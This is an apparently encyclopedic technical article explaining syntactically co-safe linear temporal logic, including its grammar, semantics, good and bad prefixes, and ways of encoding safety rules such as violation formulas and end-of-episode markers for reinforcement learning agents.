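# Syntactically co-safe linear temporal logic (scLTL) for safety constraints on learning agents

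## Episodes, traces, and safety and co-safety properties

Syntactically co-safe linear temporal logic (scLTL) is a formal language for describing how events follow one another in time. It is a restricted part of linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists have used since the late 1970s to state what a program should do over its whole run. The restriction guarantees that if a run makes an scLTL formula true, some finite beginning of that run is enough to show it. This is useful for robots and for software agents that learn by trial and error, because they can only be observed for a finite time. However, scLTL can't directly express the most common kind of safety rule, such as "never enter a red square", because no finite stretch of good behaviour can establish that the rule will always hold. Such a rule has to be expressed indirectly, for instance by describing the violation instead.

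### Agents, episodes and labels

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe this process as a loop in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which maps states to actions or to probabilities over actions, and it learns by adjusting the policy to increase the total reward. Many tasks divide naturally into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Each episode runs from a starting state to a terminal state, and then the environment resets.

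A single-number reward lets the agent trade one thing against another. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot earns +1 for each empty can it collects and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it, so four extra cans from a risky search outweigh one dead battery. That may be fine for a can collector, but for rules that nobody wants traded away, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) has the agent maximise reward subject to keeping the rule with probability at least 1 − ε, where the user picks the small number ε. The rule then has to be defined separately from the reward.

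A labelling function connects the environment to that definition. The designer picks a set of atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about one time step, such as "the agent is in a red square". The labelling function L labels each state with the set of propositions that hold there. With two propositions a and b, there are four possible labels: ∅, {a}, {b} and {a, b}. An episode through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … produces the trace L(s₀) L(s₁) L(s₂) …, and a prefix of the trace is its beginning up to some step.

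An LTL formula describes only the trace, so it cannot capture anything the labels miss. In *Sampling-based Motion Planning with Temporal Goals*, Bhatia, Kavraki and Vardi (2010) study robots that move continuously through a mapped area. They build the trace by recording, at a fixed sampling interval, which regions of interest contain the robot, so the trace omits any region that the robot enters and leaves between two samples. They treat the robot as a point when they evaluate propositions, and they leave obstacles out of the propositions because a separate collision checker handles those using the robot's real shape.

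### Rules about one state and rules about order

Take a grid of nine squares on which an agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | start | lab | plain |
| Row 2 | disinfection station | plain | goal |
| Row 3 | plain | red | plain |

There are four atomic propositions, *red*, *lab*, *disinfect* and *goal*, each true when the agent stands on the matching square. The start and the plain squares have the empty label. Suppose the agent goes down to the station, across to the centre, up into the lab, back to the centre and on to the goal. The trace is

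∅ {disinfect} ∅ {lab} ∅ {goal}

Checking the rule "not in a red square" only requires looking at each of the six labels separately. None contains *red*, and their order doesn't matter.

"No entry to the lab before disinfection" is another matter. The label {lab} is acceptable here only because {disinfect} came two steps earlier. The agent could have gone round the other way, from the start into the lab, down to the centre, across to the station, back to the centre and on to the goal:

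∅ {lab} ∅ {disinfect} ∅ {goal}

This episode has the same six labels from the same squares, but this time the agent broke the rule on its first move. A reader who inspects the labels one at a time can't tell the two episodes apart.

The agent has the same problem. When it stands in the centre, whether it may step up into the lab depends on where it has been, and a policy based only on the current square can't take that into account. Goodall and Belardinelli note that such memoryless policies may miss the required safety probability or earn less reward than they could when the rules are more complex than simple state-by-state ones. Adding a "has disinfected" flag to the state would fix this and turn the order rule into a rule about single states. Much of the machinery around scLTL is for deriving that extra memory from the formula, so that nobody has to design the flags by hand.

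The English wording of the lab rule is also ambiguous. *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic* (Sistla, 1994) discusses a rule of the same form, that a system never allocates a resource unless there is a request for it. In the simple version, one request permits every later allocation. A stricter version requires a new request between any two allocations. For the lab, this is the difference between disinfecting once per episode and disinfecting before every visit. The first episode above satisfies both versions because it contains only one visit, so it would not show which one the designer wrote down.

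### Good and bad prefixes

Anyone monitoring an agent during an episode has seen only a prefix. What they can conclude depends on whether some continuation could still change the answer, and the standard definitions make this exact. A property is a set of infinite traces, namely those that keep the rule. In the terms of Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, for a property P and a finite prefix x:

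- x is a bad prefix if, for every infinite continuation y, the trace xy lies outside P;
- x is a good prefix if, for every infinite continuation y, the trace xy lies in P.

Every extension of a bad prefix is bad, and every extension of a good prefix is good. P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a bad prefix, and a co-safety property if every trace in P has a good prefix.

"Never red" is a safety property. A trace that violates it has *red* in its label at some step, and the prefix up to that step is bad because nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. Intuitively, as Alpern and Schneider (1985) explain in *Defining Liveness*, the "bad thing" must be irremediable and must happen at an identifiable point. "Eventually reach the goal" is a co-safety property. A trace that satisfies it has *goal* in its label at some step, and every prefix that includes that step is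 good, whatever the agent does next.

*A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) gives the theorem that a formula is safe if and only if its negation is co-safe, and that each bad prefix for the formula is a good prefix for the negation. For example, a trace violates "never red" exactly when it satisfies "eventually red", so a bad prefix for "never red" is a good prefix for "eventually red".

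The property "never red" has no good prefix, because however long a trace has avoided *red*, the next label might contain it. Similarly, "eventually reach the goal" has no bad prefix, because an agent that has not yet reached the goal may still do so. The definitions cover all continuations, including ones the environment could never produce, so even an agent in a sealed room without red squares has not completed a good prefix for "never red".

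Some properties have both good and bad prefixes. *Incremental Temporal Logic Synthesis of Control Policies for Robots* (Wongpiromsarn, Ulusoy and colleagues, 2012) considers a vehicle at a pedestrian crossing that must not collide with anyone until it reaches the far side. Every trace that satisfies the formula includes an arrival without a collision, which completes a good prefix, so the property is co-safe. A collision on the way completes a bad prefix. However, the property is not a safety property, because a vehicle that stops halfway forever violates it without completing a bad prefix. The formula also allows collisions after the arrival, which is a problem only if the episode continues past that point.

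Co-safety is easily confused with liveness, which is traditionally paired with safety. Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one for which every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. "Eventually reach the goal" is both live and co-safe. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is live but not co-safe, because a new request can always arrive and go unanswered, so no finite prefix guarantees that the property holds. Adding a deadline turns such a requirement into a safety property, because a finite prefix is enough to show that the deadline was missed. Sistla's example is the rule that whenever a request occurs, an allocation follows within the next two states.

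### Why the traces are infinite

Episodes end, but safety and co-safety are defined over infinite traces, partly because of where the definitions come from. Kupferman and Vardi write about nonterminating systems. Alpern and Schneider also want to cover programs that stop, so they turn a finished run into an infinite one by repeating its final state. Reinforcement learning has a similar device. In lecture slides for a University of Alberta course, Machado adds an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end of an episode and never leaves, so that one notation for total reward covers both episodes and tasks that never end.

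Under the first convention, the grid episode continues as {goal} {goal} {goal} …, and "never red" is true of the result. But the repetition can make other properties false. Alpern and Schneider mention the property that a variable has different values in any two successive states. A program could satisfy this property at every step it took and still violate it after stopping, only because the padding repeats the final state.

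Co-safe formulas avoid much of this. Once a trace has a good prefix, every continuation satisfies the formula, including any padding, so the designer's choice of convention doesn't matter. Because their robots' trajectories are finite, Bhatia and colleagues use only syntactically co-safe LTL formulas, which they can interpret over finite traces.

The main alternative is to use finite traces instead of infinite ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) uses LTLf, a variant of LTL whose traces are finite but of no fixed length. In LTLf, "never red" is true of any finished episode without a red square. This is useful for judging an episode after it ends, but less useful during the episode, because the formula can be true of the trace so far and false one step later. A monitor whose verdict must be final still has to account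 for how the episode might continue.

### From program verification to learning agents

Alpern and Schneider trace the distinction between safety and liveness to a 1977 paper by Leslie Lamport on proving programs correct. Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic for programs the same year (Geatti and Montanari, 2023, *The Safety Fragment of Temporal Logics on Infinite Sequences*). In 1985, Alpern and Schneider gave general definitions of safety and liveness and proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The distinction mattered because the two kinds call for different methods of proof. Sistla adds that it is also useful in practice, because one can in principle monitor a running program for violations of a safety property when a proof is not feasible.

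These definitions concern sets of traces, so it is still necessary to determine which kind of property a given formula expresses. Sistla showed that recognising safety is PSPACE-complete for arbitrary LTL formulas, so every known method can become impractically slow on long formulas. Sistla also showed that a formula expresses a safety property if its only temporal operators are "next" and a weak form of "until", which allows the awaited event never to happen, and no negation appears in front of either operator. Checking whether a formula has this form takes a single pass over its text.

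Kupferman and Vardi published their analysis in 1999 and, in journal form, in 2001. They wanted to speed up model checking, the automatic search for runs of a system that violate a specification. For general properties, that search looks for an endless bad cycle, but for a safety property a finite bad prefix is enough. However, they found that an automaton (a table of states and moves) that recognises all the bad prefixes of an LTL safety formula can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The worst case is smaller for formulas of Sistla's shape. The argument uses their negations, which contain no temporal operators except "next" and the ordinary "until". These negations are the syntactically co-safe formulas, which are often written with "eventually" as well, a special case of "until". The fragment therefore entered the literature largely through a result about safety. The idea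 of co-safety was older, and Zohar Manna and Pnueli had called such properties "guarantee" properties.

Robot planners adopted the co-safe fragment to specify tasks. Bhatia and colleagues used it for goals such as visiting one region and then either of two others, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues used it to maximise the probability that a robot completes its task among moving pedestrians. Later, in reinforcement learning, *A Framework for Following Temporal Logic Instructions with Unknown Causal Dependencies* (2022) recommended co-safe LTL for robotic tasks that have to finish in finite time. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has an agent collect an orange flag and a blue flag in either order, without touching a yellow flag before it has both.

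In all of these, the formula describes a task, and its good prefix means success. Prohibitions fit less easily. A 2021 study of shielding, in which a separate component replaces an agent's dangerous actions, did write its safety rules in scLTL and tracked them by progression, which rewrites the formula after every step. Recent work on safe learning more often starts from safety properties. Goodall and Belardinelli accept any safety property whose bad prefixes a finite automaton can recognise, which includes every safety property that LTL can express. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) monitor LTL constraints with automata and turn violations into penalties for a standard learning algorithm. A designer who uses only scLTL can detect the same bad prefixes if the formula describes the violation and the monitoring code treats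 satisfaction of the formula as a failure.

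## The grammar of scLTL and what its formulas mean

A designer builds every scLTL formula from a short list of parts. If p stands for any atomic proposition and φ for any formula already built, the whole grammar is

φ ::= true | p | ¬p | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | F φ | φ U φ

The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". X, F and U mean "next", "eventually" and "until". Negation may appear only directly before an atomic proposition, so ¬lab is an scLTL formula and ¬(F lab) is not. The grammar has no symbol for "false", but p ∧ ¬p is always false and can be used instead.

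### What each operator means

A formula is true or false of a whole trace π = σ₀ σ₁ σ₂ …, where σᵢ is the label at step i. The definitions also use πⁱ, the part of the trace from σᵢ onward. The middle column below follows Kupferman and Vardi. The examples use the first episode on the grid, ∅ {disinfect} ∅ {lab} ∅ {goal}, with {goal} repeated forever afterwards.

| Formula | π satisfies it when | Example |
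|---|---|---|
| true | always | true of this and every other trace |
| p | p is in σ₀ | *disinfect* is false, because label 0 is empty |
| ¬p | p is not in σ₀ | ¬*red* is true |
| φ ∧ ψ | π satisfies both φ and ψ | ¬*red* ∧ ¬*lab* is true |
| φ ∨ ψ | π satisfies φ or ψ or both | *lab* ∨ *disinfect* is false |
| X φ | π¹ satisfies φ | X *disinfect* is true |
| φ U ψ | for some k ≥ 0, πᵏ satisfies ψ, and πⁱ satisfies φ for every i < k | ¬*lab* U *disinfect* is true, with k = 1 |
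| F φ | for some k ≥ 0, πᵏ satisfies φ | F *goal* is true, with k = 5 |

A bare proposition such as *lab* applies only to the first label of the trace. To refer to a later visit, the designer has to put a temporal operator in front of the proposition.

U needs the most care. The formula ¬*lab* U *disinfect* is true in the first grid episode but false in the second, ∅ {lab} ∅ {disinfect} ∅ {goal}, because the agent enters the lab at step 1 and disinfects only at step 3. The right-hand side of U also has to hold at some point. An agent that stays away from both the lab and the station therefore makes the formula false, although most people would say it had kept the rule "no entry to the lab before disinfection". The left-hand side has to hold only before step k, not at step k. If the station were inside the lab, an agent could walk in, disinfect in the same step and satisfy the formula. When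 k is 0, the left-hand side doesn't have to hold at all.

The position of the brackets matters because each operator applies to the remaining trace. Both grid episodes satisfy F *disinfect* ∧ F *lab*, which doesn't specify the order of the two visits. Only the first satisfies F (*disinfect* ∧ F *lab*), which requires the agent to be in the lab at or after a step at which it disinfects.

F ψ is shorthand for true U ψ. When the left-hand side of U is "true", the condition on the earlier steps holds automatically, so the formula only requires that ψ hold at some step k.

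Geatti and Montanari point out that the reverse does not work, since no formula using only X and F means the same as p U q. If such a formula existed, it would be true on a trace with a very long run of {p} before its first {q}. Each X in the formula ties one step to the next, while each F only requires some step now or later, so a formula of fixed length ties together only a few neighbouring steps in the run. Inserting an empty label between two neighbours that no X ties together makes p U q false, but the formula stays true because F can skip the new step.

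U also makes it harder to decide whether any trace satisfies a formula. With only X and F, the problem is NP-complete, and every satisfiable formula has a satisfying prefix no longer than the formula itself. With U, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for full LTL.

### Positive normal form

Full LTL allows negation in front of any formula and also has the operators G ("always") and R ("release"). G φ holds when φ holds at every step of the trace. φ R ψ holds when ψ holds at every step up to and including the first step at which φ holds, or at every step if φ never holds.

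Every LTL formula has an equivalent in positive normal form, where negation stands only directly before atomic propositions. To find it, one pushes each negation inward with these rules:

- ¬¬φ becomes φ
- ¬(φ ∧ ψ) becomes ¬φ ∨ ¬ψ
- ¬(φ ∨ ψ) becomes ¬φ ∧ ¬ψ
- ¬X φ becomes X ¬φ
- ¬F φ becomes G ¬φ, and ¬G φ becomes F ¬φ
- ¬(φ U ψ) becomes ¬φ R ¬ψ, and ¬(φ R ψ) becomes ¬φ U ¬ψ

The rule for X requires an infinite trace, where every step has a next one. At the last step of a finite trace, X φ and X ¬φ are both false, so the rule fails.

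Take the rule that the agent must never spend two steps in a row in the lab, G (*lab* → X ¬*lab*). An implication φ → ψ abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ, so the negation of the rule works out as follows:

¬G (¬*lab* ∨ X ¬*lab*)
= F ¬(¬*lab* ∨ X ¬*lab*)
= F (*lab* ∧ ¬X ¬*lab*)
= F (*lab* ∧ X *lab*)

The last line is an scLTL formula. It is true exactly when the agent at some point spends two consecutive steps in the lab.

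Pushing a negation inward can also produce a formula outside the fragment. The formula ¬(¬*lab* U *disinfect*) may look like scLTL because it contains no G or R. Its normal form is *lab* R ¬*disinfect*, which is true of, among others, an agent that never disinfects, and no finite prefix can establish that it never will. The grammar leaves out the negation of compound formulas because negation turns F into G and U into R, which would reintroduce the excluded operators. Implications carry the same risk, because everything to the left of the arrow is under a negation. For example, F *lab* → F *disinfect* has the normal form G ¬*lab* ∨ F *disinfect*, which contains G.

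scLTL leaves out G because G φ requires φ to hold at infinitely many steps. φ R ψ is equivalent to G ψ ∨ (ψ U (φ ∧ ψ)), so a trace can satisfy it in two ways. Either ψ holds up to and including a step where φ also holds, which a finite prefix can show, or ψ holds forever, which a finite prefix generally can't show.

### Why every satisfied formula has a good prefix

The proof that every trace satisfying an scLTL formula has a good prefix also gives a way to calculate its length. The first n labels of a trace π *suffice* for φ if every infinite trace that begins with them satisfies φ, that is, if they form a good prefix. If n labels suffice, so does any larger number.

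We can prove by induction on the grammar that whenever π satisfies an scLTL formula, a finite number of labels is enough to establish this. We check the smallest formulas directly, then prove the claim for each larger formula by assuming it holds for the formula's parts.

- **true**: no labels are needed.
- **p and ¬p**: one label suffices, because only σ₀ matters.
- **φ ∧ ψ**: π satisfies both parts. If n labels suffice for φ and m for ψ, the larger of n and m suffices for both.
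- **φ ∨ ψ**: π satisfies at least one part, and whatever suffices for that part suffices here.
- **X φ**: π¹ satisfies φ, and n labels of π¹ suffice. Together with σ₀ that makes n + 1 labels of π.
- **φ U ψ**: there is a step k such that πᵏ satisfies ψ and πⁱ satisfies φ for each i < k. If m labels of πᵏ suffice for ψ, they end after k + m labels of π. If nᵢ labels of πⁱ suffice for φ, they end after i + nᵢ labels. The largest of these k + 1 numbers suffices for the whole formula.
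- **F φ**: this is the case of U with "true" on the left, so k + m labels suffice.

On the first grid episode, a prefix of four labels satisfies F (*disinfect* ∧ X F *lab*): ∅ {disinfect} ∅ {lab}. The agent disinfects at step 1 and reaches the lab at step 3. Counting from step 1, *disinfect* needs one label. F *lab* needs two labels counting from step 2, and the X in front adds one, making three. The conjunction needs the larger of 1 and 3, and the outer F adds the one label before step 1, making four. The formula sets no upper limit on this number, so if the agent wandered for a thousand steps before disinfecting, the prefix would have to be correspondingly longer.

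The same argument fails for G. A trace satisfying G φ satisfies φ from every step, and a finite number of labels suffices for each step, but there are infinitely many of these numbers and they have no largest member. For U there are only k + 1 of them. The argument also fails for negation. The induction provides a good prefix when φ is true, but a proof for ¬φ would need a bad prefix for φ whenever φ is false, and a trace can violate F *goal* without having a bad prefix.

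Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022) prove a slightly stronger form of the result in *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages*. An infinite trace satisfies a formula of this kind exactly when some finite prefix satisfies it under the finite-trace reading of the operators, and every longer prefix then satisfies it too. An ordinary finite-trace evaluator can therefore monitor scLTL formulas, because its result stays true once it becomes true. This property relies on X being false at the last step of a finite trace. Finite-trace logics often include a "weak" next operator that is true there by default. With that operator, a one-label trace can satisfy a formula that no continuation of the trace could satisfy.

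The proof does not always construct the shortest good prefix. For X q ∨ X ¬q it constructs a prefix of two labels, although every trace satisfies the formula and so the empty prefix is already good. This delay is harmless here, but it also occurs in some monitors.

### Recognising a co-safe formula

The syntactic test for co-safety puts a formula into positive normal form and scans it for G and R. A formula that contains neither operator is co-safe, but one that contains either may or may not be.

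The semantic test asks whether the property is co-safe, however the designer wrote the formula. As with safety, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Kupferman and Vardi's algorithm tests for safety, so one applies it to the negation ψ = ¬φ of the formula in question:

1. Build an automaton that reads infinite traces and accepts those that satisfy ψ.
2. Delete every state from which it can no longer accept anything, and make all remaining states accepting. The new automaton accepts exactly the traces that have no bad prefix for ψ.
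3. Use a model checker to test whether all of these traces satisfy ψ. If they do, ψ is a safety property and φ is co-safe.

The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, but the algorithm uses only polynomial memory if it generates states as needed.

There is probably no easy way to recognise whether an LTL formula is co-safe, as an argument similar to one in Geatti and Montanari's slides shows. Let φ be any LTL formula and p a proposition that does not occur in it. If no trace satisfies φ, then no trace satisfies φ ∧ G p, so φ ∧ G p is co-safe because no trace needs a good prefix. If some trace does satisfy φ, then making p true at every step of it gives a trace that satisfies φ ∧ G p. This trace has no good prefix, since p could be false at the step after any prefix, so φ ∧ G p is not co-safe. A program that recognised co-safety could therefore decide whether any LTL formula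 is satisfiable, a problem that Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved PSPACE-complete in 1985.

The two tests disagree on formulas such as F (p ∧ (G q ∨ F ¬q)). The G puts it outside the grammar. But q either holds forever or is false at some point, so the inner bracket is true of every trace, and the whole formula means F p. Here the redundancy is easy to spot. It is much less obvious in this formula, the negation of one of Kupferman and Vardi's examples:

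(F (¬q ∧ G F ¬p) ∨ F (¬r ∧ G F p)) ∧ F ¬q ∧ F ¬r

G F p means that p is true infinitely often. On any infinite trace, p is either true infinitely often or false infinitely often, so whenever F ¬q and F ¬r both hold, at least one half of the first bracket holds too. The whole formula is therefore equivalent to F ¬q ∧ F ¬r. Kupferman and Vardi do not expect many such formulas in practice and suggest warning the user that the specification is needlessly complicated.

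However, the scan also rejects some reasonable formulas that express co-safe properties. "Stay out of the lab until you have disinfected, and do disinfect at some point" translates naturally to (*disinfect* R ¬*lab*) ∧ F *disinfect*. Confirming that the R part holds requires the whole trace only if *disinfect* never happens, and F *disinfect* rules that out. The formula is therefore co-safe, and it is equivalent to ¬*lab* U (*disinfect* ∧ ¬*lab*), which is in scLTL. A designer whose formula is rejected can look for a similar rewriting before concluding that the property is not co-safe.

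### Whether the grammar loses anything

Such a rewriting always exists, because every co-safe property that LTL can express has an scLTL formula. Edward Chang, Manna and Pnueli published this result in 1992. In 2017, *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* still called it an open question whether every safe LTL formula has an equivalent without U in positive normal form, which is the same question by negation, and conjectured that the answer was yes. According to Cimatti and colleagues, the 1992 proof was only a sketch that relied on two difficult translations from other works, and some authors still presented the problem as open in 2021.

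Cimatti and colleagues set out to give a self-contained proof. Their abstract and introduction swap "until" and "release", but their formal definitions are correct. Both proofs start from the fact that any co-safe LTL property can be written as F α, where α describes only the present and the past. For example, p U q becomes "at some step, q holds now and p held at every earlier step". A trace then has the property exactly when α holds at the end of some finite prefix.

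Next, Cimatti and colleagues turn α into an ordinary LTL formula about that finite prefix. The formula may contain G, which is easy to remove on a finite trace. If *last* is a formula that holds only at the final step, then G φ means φ U (φ ∧ *last*). With the weak next operator, *last* can be written as "weak next false". Infinite traces have no final step, so the proof must also remove *last*. To do this, Cimatti and colleagues use first-order logic, whose formulas refer directly to positions in the trace. They allow "there is a later position such that …" without limit but "for all positions …" only between two given positions, and then translate the result back into X and U.

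The translation back, as printed, has a gap. It describes a trace by a fixed number of milestone positions, with a condition on the labels between neighbouring milestones, and each condition constrains only one label at a time. Such conditions can't express (a ∨ X b) U c. A trace can satisfy this formula by alternating ∅ and {a, b} any number of times before c. If the alternation is long enough, the condition on some stretch between two milestones must permit both labels. It then also permits two empty labels in a row, which the formula forbids. This step therefore needs a richer set of conditions, but the theorem doesn't depend on it, because Chang, Manna and Pnueli's proof takes a different route after the common starting point.

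The theorem guarantees that an scLTL formula exists, but not that it is short or easy to find. Kupferman and Vardi listed automatically simplifying their most convoluted safety formulas as an open problem. They noted that a translation through the automaton for the bad prefixes would be nonelementary, meaning no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the size of the result. Cimatti and colleagues' translation from first-order logic has the same worst case, and in 2022 they left open whether a polynomial translation exists. A designer will usually do better to write the property in scLTL from the start than to convert it afterwards.

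The theorem also covers only properties that LTL can express. "The agent first reaches the goal after an even number of steps" is a co-safe property, and an automaton can check it by switching between two states until the goal appears. But LTL cannot count steps modulo two, so no LTL formula, and therefore no scLTL formula, can express this property.

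## Writing a safety rule without an "always" operator

"Never enter a red square" is one of the simplest safety rules, but scLTL can't express it. The rule is G ¬*red* in LTL, and it has no good prefixes, because an agent that has avoided red squares so far could still enter one later. scLTL therefore seems at first to be the wrong language for safety constraints.

An alternative to scLTL is the opposite fragment, which has G and R where scLTL has F and U. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) gives its grammar. The paper also combines the two fragments in the specification G ¬T₀ ∧ F W₂ ∧ (¬W₂ U W₁), which means that T₀ is never true and that W₁ and W₂ become true in that order. A designer whose tools handle both fragments can write G ¬*red*. A designer who has only scLTL can instead describe the violation, tie the rule to the end of the episode, or limit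 it to a fixed number of steps.

### Describing the violation

The formula F *red* becomes true at the first red label, so monitoring it catches every violation as early as monitoring G ¬*red* would. The only difference is that "true" now means the rule has been broken.

For a longer rule, the designer negates the whole formula and pushes the negation inward, which turns every G into F and every R into U. Every rule in the safe grammar therefore has a violation formula in scLTL with the same number of temporal operators.

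Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, give an example for an underwater robot that has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish. The robot must "always escape from coral reefs in 1 step", which they write as

G (*coral* → X ¬*coral*)

This has the same form as the earlier rule against two consecutive steps in the lab, so the violation formula is

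F (*coral* ∧ X *coral*)

On the trace ∅ {coral} {coral}, this formula becomes true at the third label. On ∅ {coral} ∅ {coral} ∅, it has not become true, and a robot could continue this pattern indefinitely because the rule limits the length of each visit, not the number of visits.

The trace ∅ ∅ {coral} is harder to judge if the episode ends there. If the designer extends the trace by repeating the final label, the robot has broken the rule, but if the designer adds an empty label, the robot has left the reef in time. A monitor that stops at the end of the trace records no violation. A designer who wants to forbid finishing in the reef can add an atomic proposition *end* that is true only at the last step, and write F (*coral* ∧ (*end* ∨ X *coral*)).

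The rule's effect also depends on what counts as a step. Watanabe and colleagues model the mission as a game in which the robot and the fish move in turn, and every state has a label, including those that follow a move by the fish. A robot that enters the reef is still there after the fish has moved, so the trace contains {coral} {coral} however quickly the robot leaves. On such traces, the rule forbids the robot to enter the reef at all, except on the last move. To give the robot one move to get out, the violation formula must require a third consecutive *coral* label: F (*coral* ∧ X (*coral* ∧ X *coral*)).

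*Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (2021) has a rule of the same shape, G ¬(*d* ∧ X *d*), which forbids spending two consecutive steps in a particular grid cell. Its violation formula is F (*d* ∧ X *d*). The rule allows single-step visits, but in the two cells on either side, the trained agent kept only the action that leads away from that cell. The agent's moves in this grid don't always go in the intended direction, so entering the cell presumably risked staying there for a second step.

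Violation formulas also appear in papers that use the safe grammar for their rules. Watanabe and colleagues first build a DFA, a finite table of states and moves, that accepts the traces that break the rule. They then swap its accepting and non-accepting states to get an automaton for safe behaviour. For the coral rule, three states are enough: the last label was not coral, the last label was coral, and the rule is broken. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a DFA that accepts exactly the bad prefixes of a rule.

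Because "true" means a violation here, it is easy to make mistakes when combining formulas. An agent breaks a set of rules when it breaks any one of them, so violation formulas have to be joined with ∨. For the red squares and the reef together, the formula is F *red* ∨ F (*coral* ∧ X *coral*). With ∧ in place of the ∨, the monitor wouldn't report a violation until the agent had broken both rules. A task formula such as F *goal* needs a separate monitor, because it becomes true when the agent succeeds. Code that gives a reward whenever any formula becomes true would reward the agent for entering a red square.

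The method works only for safety rules. The negation of "every request eventually gets an answer" is F (*request* ∧ G ¬*answer*), which still contains G. If the rule sets a deadline of two steps after the request, the violation formula is F (*request* ∧ X (¬*answer* ∧ X ¬*answer*)), which is in scLTL.

### Tying the rule to the end of the episode

Many designers would rather have a formula that is true when the agent has behaved well. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, get one by using an end marker, an atomic proposition that is true only at the end of an episode. Their rule for a grid with red squares is

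¬*agent_in_red_square* U *episode_ended*

or ¬*red* U *end* for short. They use the same pattern for a car that must stop before the edge of a cliff, with "fallen off the cliff" in place of "in a red square". The formula becomes true when an episode finishes without a red label, and it becomes false as soon as the agent enters a red square before the end.

However, the rule misses a violation at the last step, because the left-hand side of U no longer has to hold there. If the car goes over the edge in the step that ends the episode, the last label contains both propositions, and the trace satisfies the rule.

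How much this matters depends on how episodes end. If they always run for 500 steps, as in He and colleagues' grid, the gap covers one step in 500. But many environments end the episode as soon as something goes wrong. In the grid world of *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, stepping on a bomb ends the episode. If the marker came on at that same step, every violation would coincide with it, and ¬*bomb* U *end* would be true of every finished episode, including those that ended with the agent stepping on a bomb.

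There are two simple repairs. One is to change the formula to

¬*red* U (*end* ∧ ¬*red*)

so that the last step has to be free of red as well. The other is to leave the formula alone and put the marker on an extra state after the last real one, so that ∅ ∅ {red, end} becomes ∅ ∅ {red} {end}. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection* takes this second route, with a separate end-of-trace symbol that follows the final transition. The extra state is convenient because it fixes every rule of this form at once. But it also adds a label to the trace, and rules that contain X will read that label. Under the coral rule, for instance, an empty extra label would count as an escape from the reef.

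The table compares the original formula, the repaired one, and a version with "weak until" (W), which can hold even if the awaited event never happens.

| Trace | ¬*red* U *end* | ¬*red* U (*end* ∧ ¬*red*) | ¬*red* W *end* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ ∅ {end} | true | true | true |
| ∅ {red} {end} | false | false | false |
| ∅ ∅ {red, end} | true | false | true |
| ∅ ∅ {red} {end} | false | false | false |
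| ∅ ∅ ∅ … forever | false | false | true |

Definitions of U vary, so the third trace is worth testing in whatever tool will do the monitoring. Shah and colleagues require the left side of U to hold at the final step as well, which would close the gap without any repair. They also require the awaited event to come strictly later than the current step, so the meaning of the same formula can differ at both ends of the interval. Spot, a software toolkit for temporal logic, has a "strong release" operator, M, that expresses the repaired rule directly as *end* M ¬*red*.

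In the last row of the table, the agent never enters a red square and the episode never ends, so ¬*red* U *end* is false even though the agent has done nothing wrong. No prefix of its trace is bad, because *end* could still become true at the next step. The end-marker formula is therefore co-safe but not a safety formula, even though it encodes a safety rule.

Weak until gives the intuitively right answer here, but it is not available in scLTL. In lecture slides, Jackson (2023), in *Linear Temporal Logic*, lists the two identities that connect the operators:

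φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ
φ U ψ = (φ W ψ) ∧ F ψ

The G in the first line puts W outside the fragment. In the second line, ¬*red* U *end* combines the weak rule with F *end*, which states that the episode ends. If every episode ends, F *end* is always true and the two versions agree.

In practice the claim can fail even when the episode is finite, because a simulator may crash or a log may stop before the end marker. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection* treats every trace without an end marker as unsatisfied. This is consistent, but a violation rate computed this way also counts broken recordings.

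He et al. define a violation as any case where the formula does not hold. This can cause a similar confusion in the middle of an episode, because ¬*red* U *end* is not yet true halfway through a harmless one. Monitoring code that checks at each step whether the formula is true would report a violation at every step before the last, so it has to check whether the formula has become false.

### Using the goal as the marker

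Some specifications use the goal in place of a separate marker. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017), an earlier proposal for reinforcement learning, writes "avoid *b* states until *g* is reached" as ¬*b* U *g*. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection* points out that G ¬*bomb* ∧ F *goal* can become ¬*bomb* U *goal* if the goal ends the episode, the goal is not a bomb, and the trace stops there. If the goal could also be a bomb, the last-step gap would reappear. If the episode or trace continued past the goal, the agent could then walk onto a bomb, which would break the original rule but satisfy the new one.

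This version is compact, but it requires the agent to reach the goal as well as avoid bombs. An agent that stands still in a safe corner satisfies G ¬*bomb* and fails ¬*bomb* U *goal*. The difference shows up in the experiments in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection*, which trained sequence models on recorded episodes with an extra penalty for breaking the formula. One model, at one strength of the penalty, avoided every bomb and never reached a goal, so it always satisfied the safety rule and never satisfied the combined one. Another model, at its best setting for the combined rule, satisfied that rule in only 4.7% of episodes. It hit a bomb in 65%, and in the remaining 30% it avoided the bombs but didn't reach a goal. Its failure rate on the combined formula was therefore about 95%, although only 65% of episodes violated the safety rule.

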